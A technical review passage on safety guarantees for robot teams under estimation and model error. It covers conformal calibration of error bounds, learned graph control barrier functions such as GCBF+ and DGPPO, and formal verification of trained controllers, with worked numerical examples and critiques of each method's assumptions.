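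Even a carefully chosen bound can be slightly too small. In a Segway simulation by Dean and colleagues, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated position and tilt. The filter allowed for an error of at most 0.2, but the largest error in the robust run was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, although, strictly speaking, the guarantee did not apply.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid choosing an error bound beforehand. They add a term such as $\gamma_1\|q\|+\gamma_2\|q\|^2$ to the condition the filter must satisfy. The robot then stays in the original safe set if errors are small, and larger errors can take it outside by a limited amount that depends on the error. This guarantee again assumes that the action has no upper limit. In the braking example, $\|q\|=1$, so the term adds a constant amount of braking. The ordinary filter already requires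 0.92 of the available 1.0 m/s², leaving only 0.08 m/s² for this addition.

### Getting the bound from recorded errors

Conformal prediction obtains $\varepsilon$ from data. Suppose a team flies 99 test runs in a hall with motion capture, and engineers record the largest position error in each run. They take the 95th smallest of the 99 errors as the bound. If the next run is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the top five, so the bound holds with probability at least 95%. For $n$ errors and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, the bound is the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.

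The errors may have any distribution, which is an advantage over the Gaussian process bounds for model error. Errors within one run may also depend on each other, because each run contributes a single number. That number covers every measured moment of the run, so there is no need to multiply probabilities over hundreds of steps. However, 99 consecutive camera frames from one flight would not be a valid sample for a different flight. The calibration errors must also not come from the perception network's training data, as *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) stresses, because a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it has seen.

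The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. For a single set, the true coverage usually lies between about 91% and 98%. If the engineers want at least 95% confidence that their bound covers 95% of future runs, they have to take the 98th smallest error instead.

A smaller allowed failure probability $\delta$ requires more samples, with a minimum of $(1-\delta)/\delta$ (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026, *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*). A robot with ten neighbours and a total allowance of 5% can allow 0.5% for each, which requires at least $0.995/0.005=199$ samples per neighbour. With exactly 199, the bound is the largest recorded error, so a single bad run determines it.

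A joint score, which takes the largest error over all ten neighbours in each run, needs far fewer runs. Nineteen are enough for 95% coverage, even if the neighbours' errors depend on each other in any way. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a score of this kind that can also ignore a chosen number of robots, for example by requiring only four out of five to stay within their bounds. The robots compute the scores and the bound by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer.

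### When the margin changes the data

Changing the margin changes how the robots fly, and therefore what their cameras see. Suppose a camera's distance error is 10% of the distance, and the calibration flights, made without a margin, bring drones within 1 m of each other, so the recorded errors are about 10 cm. With a 10 cm margin, the drones keep further apart, where the errors are larger. They also turn away earlier, which may move a neighbour to the edge of the image. The calibration errors no longer represent the errors made with the margin, so the 95% guarantee no longer follows.

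For example, *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), a study of power grids, collects its calibration runs without the margin and then operates with it. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately and relies on measured coverage as a check.

Cherenson and Panagou instead limit how much a change of margin can change the errors. In a simplified case with one type of robot, suppose the current margin is 10 cm, the calibrated bound is 16 cm, and each centimetre of change in the margin raises the errors by at most half a centimetre. The new margin $m$ must satisfy

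$$m\ \ge\ 16+0.5\,(m-10),$$

which gives 22 cm. The robots can then fly another batch of runs with the new margin and repeat the calculation. If each centimetre of margin could raise the errors by a full centimetre, no increase would be enough. Everything depends on this sensitivity, which engineers have to derive from the coupled motion of the whole team.

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) handles the shift by dividing the possible inputs into regions and widening the bound in each according to the region's size and how quickly errors can vary within it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead reweights the calibration data to account for the change of policy.

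Adaptive conformal methods adjust the error margin during operation and do not require exchangeability. A common rule raises the margin after each miss (an error that exceeds the margin) and lowers it slightly after each hit (an error that doesn't). If a miss raises the margin by 9.5 cm and a hit lowers it by 0.5 cm, the changes balance at 19 hits per miss, so the share of misses settles at 5%.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average, as Cherenson and Panagou note of one such method, AdaptNC. In ten minutes at ten readings a second, 5% amounts to 300 misses, and the guarantee doesn't prevent them from occurring when the robots are closest. The rule also needs the true error soon afterwards. This is available for predictions of a neighbour's movement, because the robot observes a moment later where the neighbour went, but not for position estimates unless a better sensor reveals the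 true position.

### Margins that depend on the formation

A single bound for all situations has to be large enough for the worst one. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, let the margin vary with the robots' relative position. Their follower uses a camera to track a leader, which must stay in view and between 0.3 and 3 m away. Perception errors are much larger when the leader is near the edge of the image than in the centre.

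The method divides the estimated states into three regions by the value of the barrier function. For each region, it computes a separate error bound from the largest error of each calibration run that passed through it. The permitted failure probability is 1% in the region closest to the limits, 10% in the middle region and 45% in the safest. The filter subtracts a margin based on the current region's bound from each barrier function. The margin changes gradually between regions to avoid sudden jumps in the follower's commands.

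The researchers calibrated the bounds on 450 simulated runs, then sent two different wheeled robots around an oval track 100 times with each method. The follower succeeded in 95% of trials with the region-dependent margin and in 4% with no margin. It succeeded in 23% with the safest region's bound applied everywhere, because that bound was too small near the edge of the image. It succeeded in 73% with the high-risk region's bound applied everywhere. In many of the failures, the margin was so large that it left the filter no permitted action, even in easy situations.

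The comparison does not include a standard conformal bound calibrated on all regions together, so it is unclear how much of the gain from 73% to 95% such a bound would also have achieved.

The theorem behind the method guarantees only $1-(0.01+0.10+0.45)=44\%$, much less than 95%, because it adds up the failure probabilities of all the regions the follower visits. Suganda and Hu explain that many errors beyond the bound are harmless because they occur far from any limit. For a chain with two followers, the failure probabilities add up to 112%, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

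The guarantee also assumes that the same controller produced the calibration runs and the test runs. The first calibration runs must take place before the margins exist, so this assumption raises the problem described in the previous section. The experiments were simulations with one leader and one follower, and the main task was to keep the leader in view, so they provide little evidence about collisions in a larger team.

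### Acting on a belief

An error bound describes a ball around one estimate, whereas a belief is a probability distribution over all the states the robot might be in, which the robot updates after every measurement. Suppose a robot in a symmetrical building could be at either end of a corridor. A ball that covers both ends also covers everything in between. The belief has one cluster at each end, and the robot can drop one of them when it recognises a door.

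Vahs and colleagues apply the barrier condition to the belief itself, which they represent by a large number of sampled states. Their filter limits the risk that the true state is unsafe. It remains a quadratic program that can be solved in real time, even when more than 10,000 numbers describe the belief. Earlier filters of this type guaranteed safety at each moment separately, while this one uses conformal prediction to cover an entire finite period.

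Belief-space control can also reduce the uncertainty. A second controller, trained with reinforcement learning, steers the robot to places where it can learn its position. In hardware tests on a space-robotics platform, the robot started from an unknown position and located itself by detecting collisions with walls. Suganda and Hu's follower keeps the leader in view to preserve the quality of its sensing, but it doesn't seek out new information.

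Vahs and colleagues report better safety and task success than existing planners for problems with partial observations, but their method controls only one robot. In a team, each robot would also need a belief about its teammates' positions, and these beliefs would differ between robots. A belief can also be concentrated on the wrong position if the sensor model behind it omits, say, a constant bias.

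### Barriers for obstacles that are not on the map

The methods above assume that the filter knows where the obstacles are, or at least that they exist. In an unmapped area, robots have to build the barrier function from what they sense. *CoIn-SafeLink* (2025) describes one approach, which trains a classifier on states labelled safe or unsafe from sensor data and uses its output as $h$.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Online Multi-Agent Navigation in Unknown Environments*, do this for teams while the robots move. Each robot trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, using information from neighbours that may have seen an obstacle from another angle. Retraining on everything would be slow, so a graph neural network predicts which neighbours have the most useful information, and the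 robot trains only on theirs. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is safe, and it outperformed existing methods in various unknown environments.

This solves a different problem from handling a known bound $\varepsilon$. The classifier places the boundary where the labelled points are, and if a neighbour's estimate of its own position is off by 20 cm, the obstacle points it shares are off by 20 cm too. *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation* (Long, Qian and colleagues, 2020) includes such errors for a robot that learns the distance to nearby surfaces from range readings. Its condition allows for errors in both the learned distance and its gradient. The gradient error multiplies the action, so the margin again grows with the size of the action.

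Cui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Observation-Based Certifiable Safe Policy for Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation*, combined a barrier based on laser scans with a trained multi-robot policy. For every occupied cell around the robot, $h$ is the measured distance minus both the minimum distance and the distance the robot will cover in a short time at its current velocity. A neural network predicts the next scan, which the filter uses to estimate how $h$ will change. In 60 simulated runs with four or eight robots, no robot collided, whereas 4% to 24% of robots did with a policy trained without the barrier. Teams of four were slower with the barrier, taking 21 to 25 seconds instead of 12 to 13.

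With 60 runs, the true rate could still be about 5% per run. Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, the filter may relax its constraint when it finds no solution, and the predicted scan may be wrong.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) limits the harm a learning error can do. Its network learns only how much to subtract from the measured distance to account for the robot's speed and turning ability, and this amount is never negative. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps a detected obstacle, however badly the network has learned. The robot could still collide if its sensors miss an obstacle or if the network subtracts too little for the robot's speed.

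### Both errors at once

If the gap is overestimated by 0.2 m and weak batteries also reduce the relative braking to 0.7 m/s², the robots need 1.21 m to stop with the required separation but have only 0.8 m. They would stop 9 cm apart. The table shows what a filter has to require if it is given the size of each error.

| Errors allowed for | Smallest reported gap at 1.3 m/s | Highest closing speed at a reported gap of 1.5 m |
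|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 m | 1.41 m/s |
| Gap overestimated by 0.2 m | 1.55 m | 1.26 m/s |
| Braking reduced to 0.7 m/s² | 1.71 m | 1.18 m/s |
| Both | 1.91 m | 1.06 m/s |

Here the extra distances add up, but the extra distance needed to allow for an error in speed depends on the brakes. If the sensors underestimate the closing speed by 0.1 m/s, the robots need 14 cm more distance with good brakes and 19 cm more with weak ones.

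The two errors are also hard to tell apart. A robot that learns its model error from past motion compares predicted with measured movement, so it can mistake measurement noise for an unknown force. If it estimates acceleration from three position readings taken 0.1 s apart, noise of 1 mm per reading causes an error of about 0.24 m/s², nearly as large as the braking loss of 0.3 m/s². With noise of 5 cm, the error is about 12 m/s². Averaging reduces the error but adds delay, as it does for velocity estimates. The robust filter of Cheng and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming perfect measurements.

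In a real team, one error can also cause the other. When a drone enters the downwash of a neighbour above, it loses thrust and tilts, which turns its camera and worsens its estimate of the neighbour's position. If the bound on each error holds in 95% of runs, both bounds hold together in at least 90%, however the errors are related, as long as each bound was calibrated with the other error present.

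For a single robot, *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) handles both errors in one calculation. Conformal prediction bounds the largest estimation error at the measurement times in a run, and a second formula bounds the error's growth between measurements. For example, if the error is at most 10 cm at one reading and grows at a rate of at most its current size per second plus 0.5 m/s, it stays below about 16 cm until the next reading 0.1 s later. A reachability calculation then finds the states from which the robot can stay safe despite these errors.

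The method assumes that the dynamics are known apart from a bounded disturbance. It also assumes that the combined disturbance in the estimator's motion is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the measured and expected sensor output. If the multiple is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Like the calculation for pairs of air taxis, this one uses a grid over all states, so it would quickly become too large for a whole team.

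*Decentralized Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance with Model Predictive Path Integral* (2025) covers teams. Each robot plans its own actions, allowing for random deviations in how it carries them out and for noise in its estimates of its neighbours' positions and velocities. But the method assumes that every robot knows its own state exactly, which would not hold under a shifted GPS signal. Random deviations at each step also poorly describe the effect of a weak battery, which reduces braking throughout a flight.

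Cherenson and Panagou's framework comes closest to covering both errors for a team, because its scores can measure errors in modelled or in estimated quantities. Engineers could, for example, score the difference between the actual rate of change of $h$ and the rate the filter calculated from the reported state. This score would include the effects of weak brakes, wrong positions and any interaction between them. They demonstrated the framework on carrying a load together, flying in formation around obstacles and tracking a target.

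The method assumes that missions are independent and come from the same distribution, though the robots' errors within a mission may depend on each other in any way. A team calibrated indoors with fresh batteries therefore has no guarantee outdoors with old ones. Engineers also need the true values during calibration and a valid limit on how strongly a new margin changes the errors. This limit must account for every way a change in one robot's movement affects what the others measure and do.

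## Learned barrier functions for large teams

A safety filter needs a barrier function, which engineers mostly had to write by hand or compute on a grid in the methods described so far. For two robots with known braking capabilities, the stopping-distance formula is enough. Nobody has a comparable formula for three robots that push a box together, and the grid calculation becomes too large beyond two vehicles. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks as barrier functions, usually on simulated teams of three to eight robots, and then tested some of them on teams of hundreds.

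### Why hand-made barriers run out

In continuous time, motor limits rule out most candidate barrier functions. Without those limits, nearly any smooth function of the state could serve as a barrier, because some action would always raise it fast enough. Finding a barrier is even harder in discrete time, because the barrier condition then contains the next state, which may depend on the action in a complicated way.

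*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) compared several hand-made barriers in simulation. One kind combined the distance between two robots with its rate of change and ignored motor limits. With a strict setting ($\alpha=0.1$), the robots were about as safe as with a learned barrier, but many never reached their goals. With a looser setting ($\alpha=1$), they collided more often because the filter's commands exceeded the motors' limits. The braking barrier accounts for motor limits, and the robots braked fully whenever their filter found no permitted action. The safety rate stayed close to 100%, but again many robots did not reach their goals.

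Changes in a robot's neighbours cause a separate problem. The robot senses others only within some range $R$, so a value of $h$ computed from its neighbours can jump when one of them enters or leaves that range. In the braking example with $R=1.5$ m, a neighbour approaching at 1.3 m/s enters with $h\approx0.11$ m/s, but one approaching at 1.5 m/s enters with $h\approx-0.09$ m/s, so the pair is outside the safe set before either robot can react. A range of 1.63 m would fix this case, and the theory behind GCBF+ assumes a sufficient range. But $h$ would still jump, and the usual proof that it stays non-negative requires it to change continuously.

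### Training a network as a barrier

The network takes a robot's local observation $z$ and outputs a number $h(z)$. GCBF+ trains it with three losses, one for states labelled safe, one for states labelled unsafe and one for the barrier condition:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{safe}}[\gamma-h(z)]_+\;+\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{unsafe}}[\gamma+h(z)]_+\;+\;\eta\sum_{z}\big[\gamma-\dot h(z)-\alpha h(z)\big]_+ .$$

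Here $[x]_+$ means $\max(x,0)$. The margin $\gamma=0.02$ keeps the network from settling exactly on the boundary, and the weight $\eta$ is 0.2. A network output of 0.05 gives a loss of 0.07 for an unsafe state and zero for a safe one. If $h=0.10$ and falls at 0.30 per second, the barrier condition with $\alpha=1$ fails, and the third term adds $0.2\times(0.02+0.30-0.10)=0.044$. The program estimates $\dot h$ from the change in $h$ over one simulated step of 0.03 s.

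The training labels matter as much as the formula. A state without a collision may still make one unavoidable, as when the two drones fly head-on at 4 m/s each with one metre between them. A valid $h$ cannot be positive in such a state, so the state should not be labelled safe. GCBF+ therefore labels a state as safe only if the current policy avoids collisions for the next 32 steps, about one second. It labels collisions as unsafe and leaves all other states unlabelled.

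With a look-ahead of only four steps, the safety rate dropped. Four steps last 0.12 s, and in that time the two drones would close at most 96 cm of the metre between them, so the program would wrongly label their state as safe. With 64 steps, all robots stayed safe in the tests, but training took longer to converge and 98% of the robots reached their goals.

A policy network trains alongside the barrier network. At each training state, a quadratic program takes the joint action of a simple goal-seeking controller and finds the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition, which the policy learns to imitate. In the original GCBF, the policy imitated the goal-seeking controller directly, so one loss trained it to move the robots towards their goals while another trained it to keep them apart. GCBF+ largely removes this conflict because the imitated action already satisfies the barrier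 condition under the current barrier network.

In use, each robot runs only the policy. There is no filter to correct the policy if it imitates badly.

### When neighbours enter and leave

In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained barriers that each robot evaluates from its own observations. Their method needs known dynamics and an existing controller that can do the task. Zhang and colleagues point out that MDCBF, an early framework of this type, did not distinguish cooperating robots from obstacles and did not account for changes in the set of neighbours when evaluating the barrier condition.

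The first graph control barrier function, GCBF (2023), used a graph neural network to take in any number of neighbours. GCBF+ keeps this design, with a barrier of the form

$$h_i=\xi_1\Big(\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,\xi_2(x_i,x_j)\Big).$$

The network $\xi_2$ turns each neighbour $j$ into a list of features, and $\xi_1$ turns the sum of these lists, weighted by $w_{ij}$, into one number. The weights come from an attention mechanism, a part of the network that learns which neighbours matter in the current situation. If a neighbour's weight and its rate of change are both zero at the sensing range, the neighbour's arrival or departure does not cause a jump in $h$ or its rate of change.

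No loss term forces the weights to reach zero at the sensing range. In recorded runs they approached zero near it anyway, presumably because distant robots rarely matter. But the weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so they never reach exactly zero, and the smoothness that the proof requires holds only approximately.

#### One barrier for any number of robots

The main theorem of GCBF+ covers teams of any size. If every robot's $h_i$ starts non-negative, the condition holds for every robot at all times, and no collisions occur in states where these values are non-negative, then the team never collides. The original GCBF had such a proof only for a fixed number of robots.

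The extension to large teams works because a robot's barrier depends only on its neighbourhood, which can hold only a limited number of robots without them touching. Adding a robot outside that neighbourhood does not affect the barrier. However, the barrier condition must hold in every possible neighbourhood, including very crowded ones.

In their later work on DGPPO, Zhang and colleagues calculate how large a team one has to check. That team size is the largest number of robots that can fit within a distance of twice the sensing range plus how far two robots can move in one step. With their robot radius of 0.05 and sensing range of 0.5, more than 300 robots fit even without the added distance. Training with eight robots produces few such crowds, so it doesn't establish the theorem's condition. Both theorems also assume that each robot's motion depends only on its own state and action, which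 excludes downwash between drones.

In simulation, policies trained with eight robots and eight obstacles guided more than 98% of robots safely to their goals in teams of 1,024 among 128 obstacles. In denser tests without obstacles, the safety rate with more than 1,000 robots was above 80%. In a team of 1,024, a 98% success rate still means that about 20 robots fail to reach their goals safely, and an 80% safety rate means that about 200 collide.

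Fewer robots reached their goals as the space became more crowded. The goal-seeking controller that the policy imitates cannot resolve a deadlock, and the barrier only keeps the waiting robots apart.

### DGPPO: a barrier from simulated runs

GCBF+ still needs equations of motion and a controller that can already do the task. DGPPO, which needs neither, obtains the barrier by estimating how close the team will come to a violation if it keeps following its current policy.

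#### The worst future value

Let $c(x)$ be the present safety margin, for example the smallest distance between two robots minus the permitted minimum. Let $\mu$ be a fixed policy without randomness. With signs reversed from the paper, so that positive values are safe, the barrier is

$$h(x)=\min_{k\ge0}\,c(x_k),\qquad x_0=x,\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,\mu(x_k)).$$

Suppose the two robots in the braking example have 1 m to spare, approach at 1.3 m/s and follow a policy that brakes fully at a relative 1.0 m/s². They need 0.845 m to stop, so the worst future margin is $h=0.155$ m and the state is safe. If the policy brakes only half as hard, they need 1.69 m, so $h$ is negative and the state is unsafe, even though the present distance is the same.

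The proof that $h$ is a barrier takes two lines. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin from the next step on:

$$h(x)=\min\{c(x),\,h(x')\},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad h(x')\ge h(x),$$

where $x'$ is the next state under $\mu$. Along the policy's own path, $h$ never falls. It therefore satisfies the discrete barrier condition $h(x')-h(x)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$ wherever $h(x)\ge0$.

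The Hamilton–Jacobi value used for air taxis is computed assuming the best possible actions, whereas DGPPO evaluates only its current policy, so it needs only simulated runs and not $f$ itself. The resulting safe set is smaller because it includes only states from which that policy stays safe.

#### Updating the policy

A new policy may let $h$ fall, so it can use some of the old policy's margin for the task. DGPPO uses $\alpha(h)=0.3h$, which allows each step to reduce the remaining margin by up to 30%. From $h=0.155$ m, for example, an action is acceptable if it leads to a state with $h\ge0.109$ m.

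If the new policy satisfies this condition in every state, it keeps the team within the old safe set. Its own safe set is then at least as large, and in theory repeated updates can only enlarge it.

Training alternates between collecting runs and updating three kinds of network:

1. The team runs the policy with its usual random exploration. These runs train a critic that estimates the future task cost.
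2. The team also runs a version that always takes the most likely action. These runs train the barrier, with one output for each safety constraint.
3. For every robot and step, the program computes the violation of the barrier condition,

$$v_i=\max\big\{0,\ h(o_i)-\alpha(h(o_i))-h(o_i')\big\},$$

where $o_i$ and $o_i'$ are the robot's present and next observations. With several constraints, it takes the largest violation. Multi-agent PPO then updates the policy as usual, except that it replaces the advantage $A$ with

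$$\tilde A_i=\begin{cases}A & \text{if } v_i=0,\\ -\nu\,v_i & \text{if } v_i>0.\end{cases}$$

If $h$ falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the condition holds and only the action's effect on the task matters. If $h$ falls to 0.04, the violation is 0.03, and training makes the action less likely no matter how much it helped the task. The weight $\nu$ starts at 1 and doubles halfway through training and again at three quarters, so the policy has more freedom to explore early on.

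Zhang and colleagues make this choice separately for each step. When they instead let the policy improve at the task only if the whole batch of runs satisfied the condition, it stayed safe but performed much worse, because some robot nearly always violated the condition. They argue that the safety and task updates do not interfere, but they assume that changing the policy in one state leaves it unchanged in all others. This is not true of a neural network, so they rely on the measured improvement instead.

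#### Experiments

The tests covered seven environments in three simulators. In four of them, robots with simulated laser scanners avoided obstacles while driving to assigned goals, spreading out over unassigned goals, forming a line, or driving to goals with bicycle-like steering. In a fifth, built in the physics simulator MuJoCo, robots pushed a box from the inside. In the last two, built in VMAS, a simulator for robot teams, robots pushed a package past obstacles or turned a heavy bar to a target angle.

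Most tests used three robots. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds and tested every resulting policy from 32 starting positions. DGPPO used the same settings throughout and had safety rates close to 100%, with the lowest task cost among the methods that were about as safe. Baselines that used fixed collision penalties or Lagrangian methods tended to be either safe or good at the task, depending on their settings. In the line-forming environment, DGPPO also kept its high safety rate with five and seven robots.

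The runs with laser scanners lasted 128 steps, less than four seconds of simulated time. A policy has few chances to collide in so short a run, so these rates are weak evidence of how often it would collide in an hour of operation.

Two variants, both tested only in the package task, show what the learned barrier contributes. Using the present margin $c$ directly as the barrier lowered the safety rate by about 15%. Leaving out the barrier and penalising only violations was worse still. The present margin is a weak hand-made barrier because it ignores momentum, but the stopping-distance formula would not describe robots in contact with a heavy package.

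Training the barrier on runs with random exploration made the policy less safe and worse at the task. The extra runs without exploration are therefore useful, though they double the amount of simulation.

In a further test, Zhang and colleagues trained DGPPO with eight robots and ran it with up to 512 at the same density. The safety rate was 100% with eight robots and 98.5% with 512. The risk per robot hardly grew beyond 32 robots, but about eight robots per run were still unsafe in the 512-robot team. They state that the policy cannot be used at much higher densities than in training.

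#### What the proof covers

The theorem is conditional: if the barrier condition holds in every state and the team starts inside the safe set, the team stays safe. Training reduces violations in the states that the simulated team visits. It does not establish that none remain elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. (Proving it for a finished network is a task for verification.)

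The version for robots with limited sensing also assumes that a robot can compute its worst future margin from its current observation, which is often false. Suppose a robot detects no neighbours in two situations, but in one of them a fast neighbour is just out of range and will cross its path two seconds later. The observations are identical but the worst margins differ, so no function of the observation can be right in both situations, and the network can learn only a compromise between the two margins.

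DGPPO also does not account for random dynamics. Suppose that, with gusts of wind, the worst margin is 20 cm in 99% of runs and −10 cm in the rest. A network trained by ordinary regression learns the average, 19.7 cm, so the state looks almost as safe as it would without wind, although one run in a hundred violates the limit.

### Teams of different robots

GCBF+ and DGPPO mostly assume identical robots. In a warehouse, a robot that can move sideways may meet one that steers like a car, and each has to account for what the other can do. The extension hGCBF (2026) labels each robot by type, but a label that never occurred in training carries no information about a new robot.

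*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) replaces the label with a description of how the robot can move. For each direction, a program calculates how much the robot can change its velocity within a short time, given its motors, steering and current speed. For example, a stationary robot that can accelerate at 1 m/s² in every direction can change its velocity by 0.5 m/s in any direction within half a second, whereas a stationary car cannot move sideways. The method compresses these velocity changes, together with the position of the robot's reference point, into 18 numbers, which the barrier and policy networks of all nearby robots receive.

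Training used eight robots of four types in a 10 × 10 m area. Tests used up to 128 robots in a 22 × 22 m area, more than three times the training density. With 128 robots of types seen in training, the safety rate was 98.9%, and 95.2% of robots also reached their goals.

The more informative tests used robots that were absent from training. When Kim and colleagues trained without car-like robots and then added them, the average safety rate was 86.1%, compared with 97.7% in tests with familiar types. The rate was 98.2% for a new robot that could only drive forwards. That robot steers like the car-like robots, which were included in training in that case, so it was less unfamiliar. Changing the cars' maximum steering angle from 40 to 30 or 50 degrees altered the safety rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

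Describing each robot's present state accounts for much of the benefit. In teams of 128 with unfamiliar cars, the cars' own safety rate with this description was about 42 points higher than with type labels and 23 points higher than with a description of each robot's general limits that ignored its current speed.

These changes in dynamics are real but known, because someone has to supply the new robot's equations and limits before the program can calculate its profile. If a worn battery halves a robot's acceleration and nobody updates its limits, its neighbours still receive a profile based on the original acceleration. The safety theorem again holds only if the barrier condition is met, and it assumes continuous time, whereas the policy acts in steps.

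### Learned policies with hand-made barriers

Some recent methods use barriers designed by an engineer and apply learning to coordination. *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) splits the controller of each simulated car into two levels. A high-level policy chooses a skill: cruise, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. At the lower level, a quadratic program computes the steering and acceleration. Its barriers are simple formulas for the distance to other cars and the edge of the road, while a network sets parameters such as how quickly a car may use up its safety margin.

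The hand-made barriers protect the cars from the start of training, which a learned barrier cannot do because it is still untrained. With 15 to 40 cars, depending on the road layout, 93% to 99% of cars reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road, compared with at most 34% under the Lagrangian baseline.

Both the learned choice of skills and the barriers within the skills contributed to the success rate. When the cars chose their skills at random, the rate fell to between 65% and 94%. When the skills had no barriers, it was 14% at the intersection and zero on the other four layouts. Ahmad and colleagues prove safety for cars that satisfy all barrier constraints, but their formulas use a simplified bicycle model, while the simulator runs a full physics engine. The high success rates suggest that this mismatch was tolerable on these roads. However, the paper does not test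 other degrees of mismatch, and the policy was trained with the same one.

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, use an even simpler safety check for small wheeled robots whose communication links change as they move. An attention network combines information from whichever neighbours are in range. Before a robot acts, a program predicts the resulting position and draws a safety circle around it. If the circle does not fit within the free space measured by the laser scanner, the program searches for a similar action whose circle fits.

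No robots collided in 100 simulated trials at each team size from five to eight. The share of successful trials fell from 88% to 68% as teams grew, and all the failures were timeouts. Robots already at their goals blocked the surrounding area, and the check kept the others out. In separate tests without the check, 31% to 45% of trials ended in a collision.

The check compares the robot's future position with the present scan, so it treats moving neighbours as stationary. The scan also covers only the 180 degrees ahead. The alternative actions keep at least 80% of the proposed speed, so a robot that needs to stop at once has to rely on its policy to propose stopping.

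### Tests beyond the training conditions

| Work | Dynamics unlike those in training | Sensor noise unlike that in training | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GCBF+ | only in the real flights | not varied | up to 8 drones |
| Zhang and colleagues, DGPPO | no | no | none |
| Kim and colleagues | yes, with the new model supplied | no | 5 ground robots |
| Ahmad and colleagues | no, only other lane widths and traffic | no | none |
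| Xiao and colleagues | only in the real runs | not varied | 4 ground robots |

None of the five studies increases sensor noise step by step to find the level at which the system becomes unsafe. Choi and colleagues did so for their payload drones, trained with DGPPO, and safety fell markedly. The measurement-robust margin of Dean and colleagues could in principle protect a learned barrier, but it needs limits on steepness that none of the losses above provides.

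The real flights with GCBF+ are the best evidence that a learned barrier can tolerate some model error. The policy was trained on idealised robots that accelerate exactly as commanded. For the Crazyflie drones, a laptop simulated that ideal motion 50 ms ahead and sent each drone the result as a target for its standard controller to follow. Six drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision, and eight more trials with large obstacles also succeeded. With 32 trials, the true collision rate could still be almost 9% per trial. An external system supplied the drones' positions, and the laptop calculated the laser readings from those positions, so the flights tested the dynamics much more than the perception.

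Kim and colleagues used five RoboMaster robots and imposed each robot type's limits in the control software, so their test left out the mechanical differences between real robot types. Xiao and colleagues tested perception under more demanding conditions, driving four TurtleBots through a narrow corridor with real laser scanners and positions estimated on board. Neither group reports how many runs it did on real robots.

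## Verifying and testing a trained controller before deployment

Training checks a controller only in the states that the simulated team visits. Engineers can then examine other states through formal verification or testing. Formal verification proves a property for a whole region of states, but so far it works for small networks and simple dynamics. Testing works for any controller that runs, but it gives only a statistical bound that holds only for the conditions tested.

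### Carrying a region through the control loop

A verifier starts with a region $X_0$ that contains every state in which a run may begin. With the nominal model $\hat f$ and the policy $\pi$, the states reachable from a region $X$ in one step are

$$R(X)=\{\hat f(x,\pi(x)) : x\in X\}.$$

This set is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier computes a simpler region that contains it. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) uses boxes, which have a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. The verifier then uses the new region as the starting region for the next step. If no region contains a collision state, no run from $X_0$ can collide within the steps covered.

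The network is the hard part to verify. A typical one computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0,z)$ with $z=2x-1$, and $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $z$ lies between −1 and 1, and the output between 0 and 1. Repeating this layer by layer gives valid but loose limits. Straight-line bounds are tighter. Over this range, the output is at most $(z+1)/2$ and at least both $z$ and 0. The next layer can add up such lines, so the resulting bounds reflect how the output depends on the input.

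If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can treat $z\le0$ and $z\ge0$ as separate cases, because the neuron is exactly linear in each. Splitting forty neurons this way can produce about a trillion cases, so good verifiers split only the neurons where it helps most.

Model error and measurement error both enlarge the regions. If the model error $d$ is at most $\varepsilon_d$ and the measurement error $e$ at most $\varepsilon_e$, the verifier needs a region that contains

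$$\{\hat f(x,\pi(x+e))+d : x\in X,\ \|e\|\le\varepsilon_e,\ \|d\|\le\varepsilon_d\}.$$

It bounds the network's output over a wider range of inputs because the policy acts on the reported state. It then widens the result by $\varepsilon_d$.

### Why the regions grow

A verifier can overestimate how far a robot will stray if it bounds the robot's position and correction separately, without accounting for how the correction depends on the position. For example, suppose a robot follows a straight line and corrects half of its deviation at each step. If it starts within 10 cm of the line, it is within 5 cm after one step and about 0.3 cm after five. The verifier adds a position of up to 10 cm to a correction of up to 5 cm, so its bound is 15 cm after one step and 76 cm after five.

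With a model error of up to 1 cm per step and a measurement error of up to 2 cm, the real deviation still shrinks towards a limit of 4 cm, but the separate bounds reach 102 cm after five steps. If two such robots follow parallel lines 2 m apart, the verifier can then no longer rule out a collision, even though the robots never come within 1.8 m of each other.

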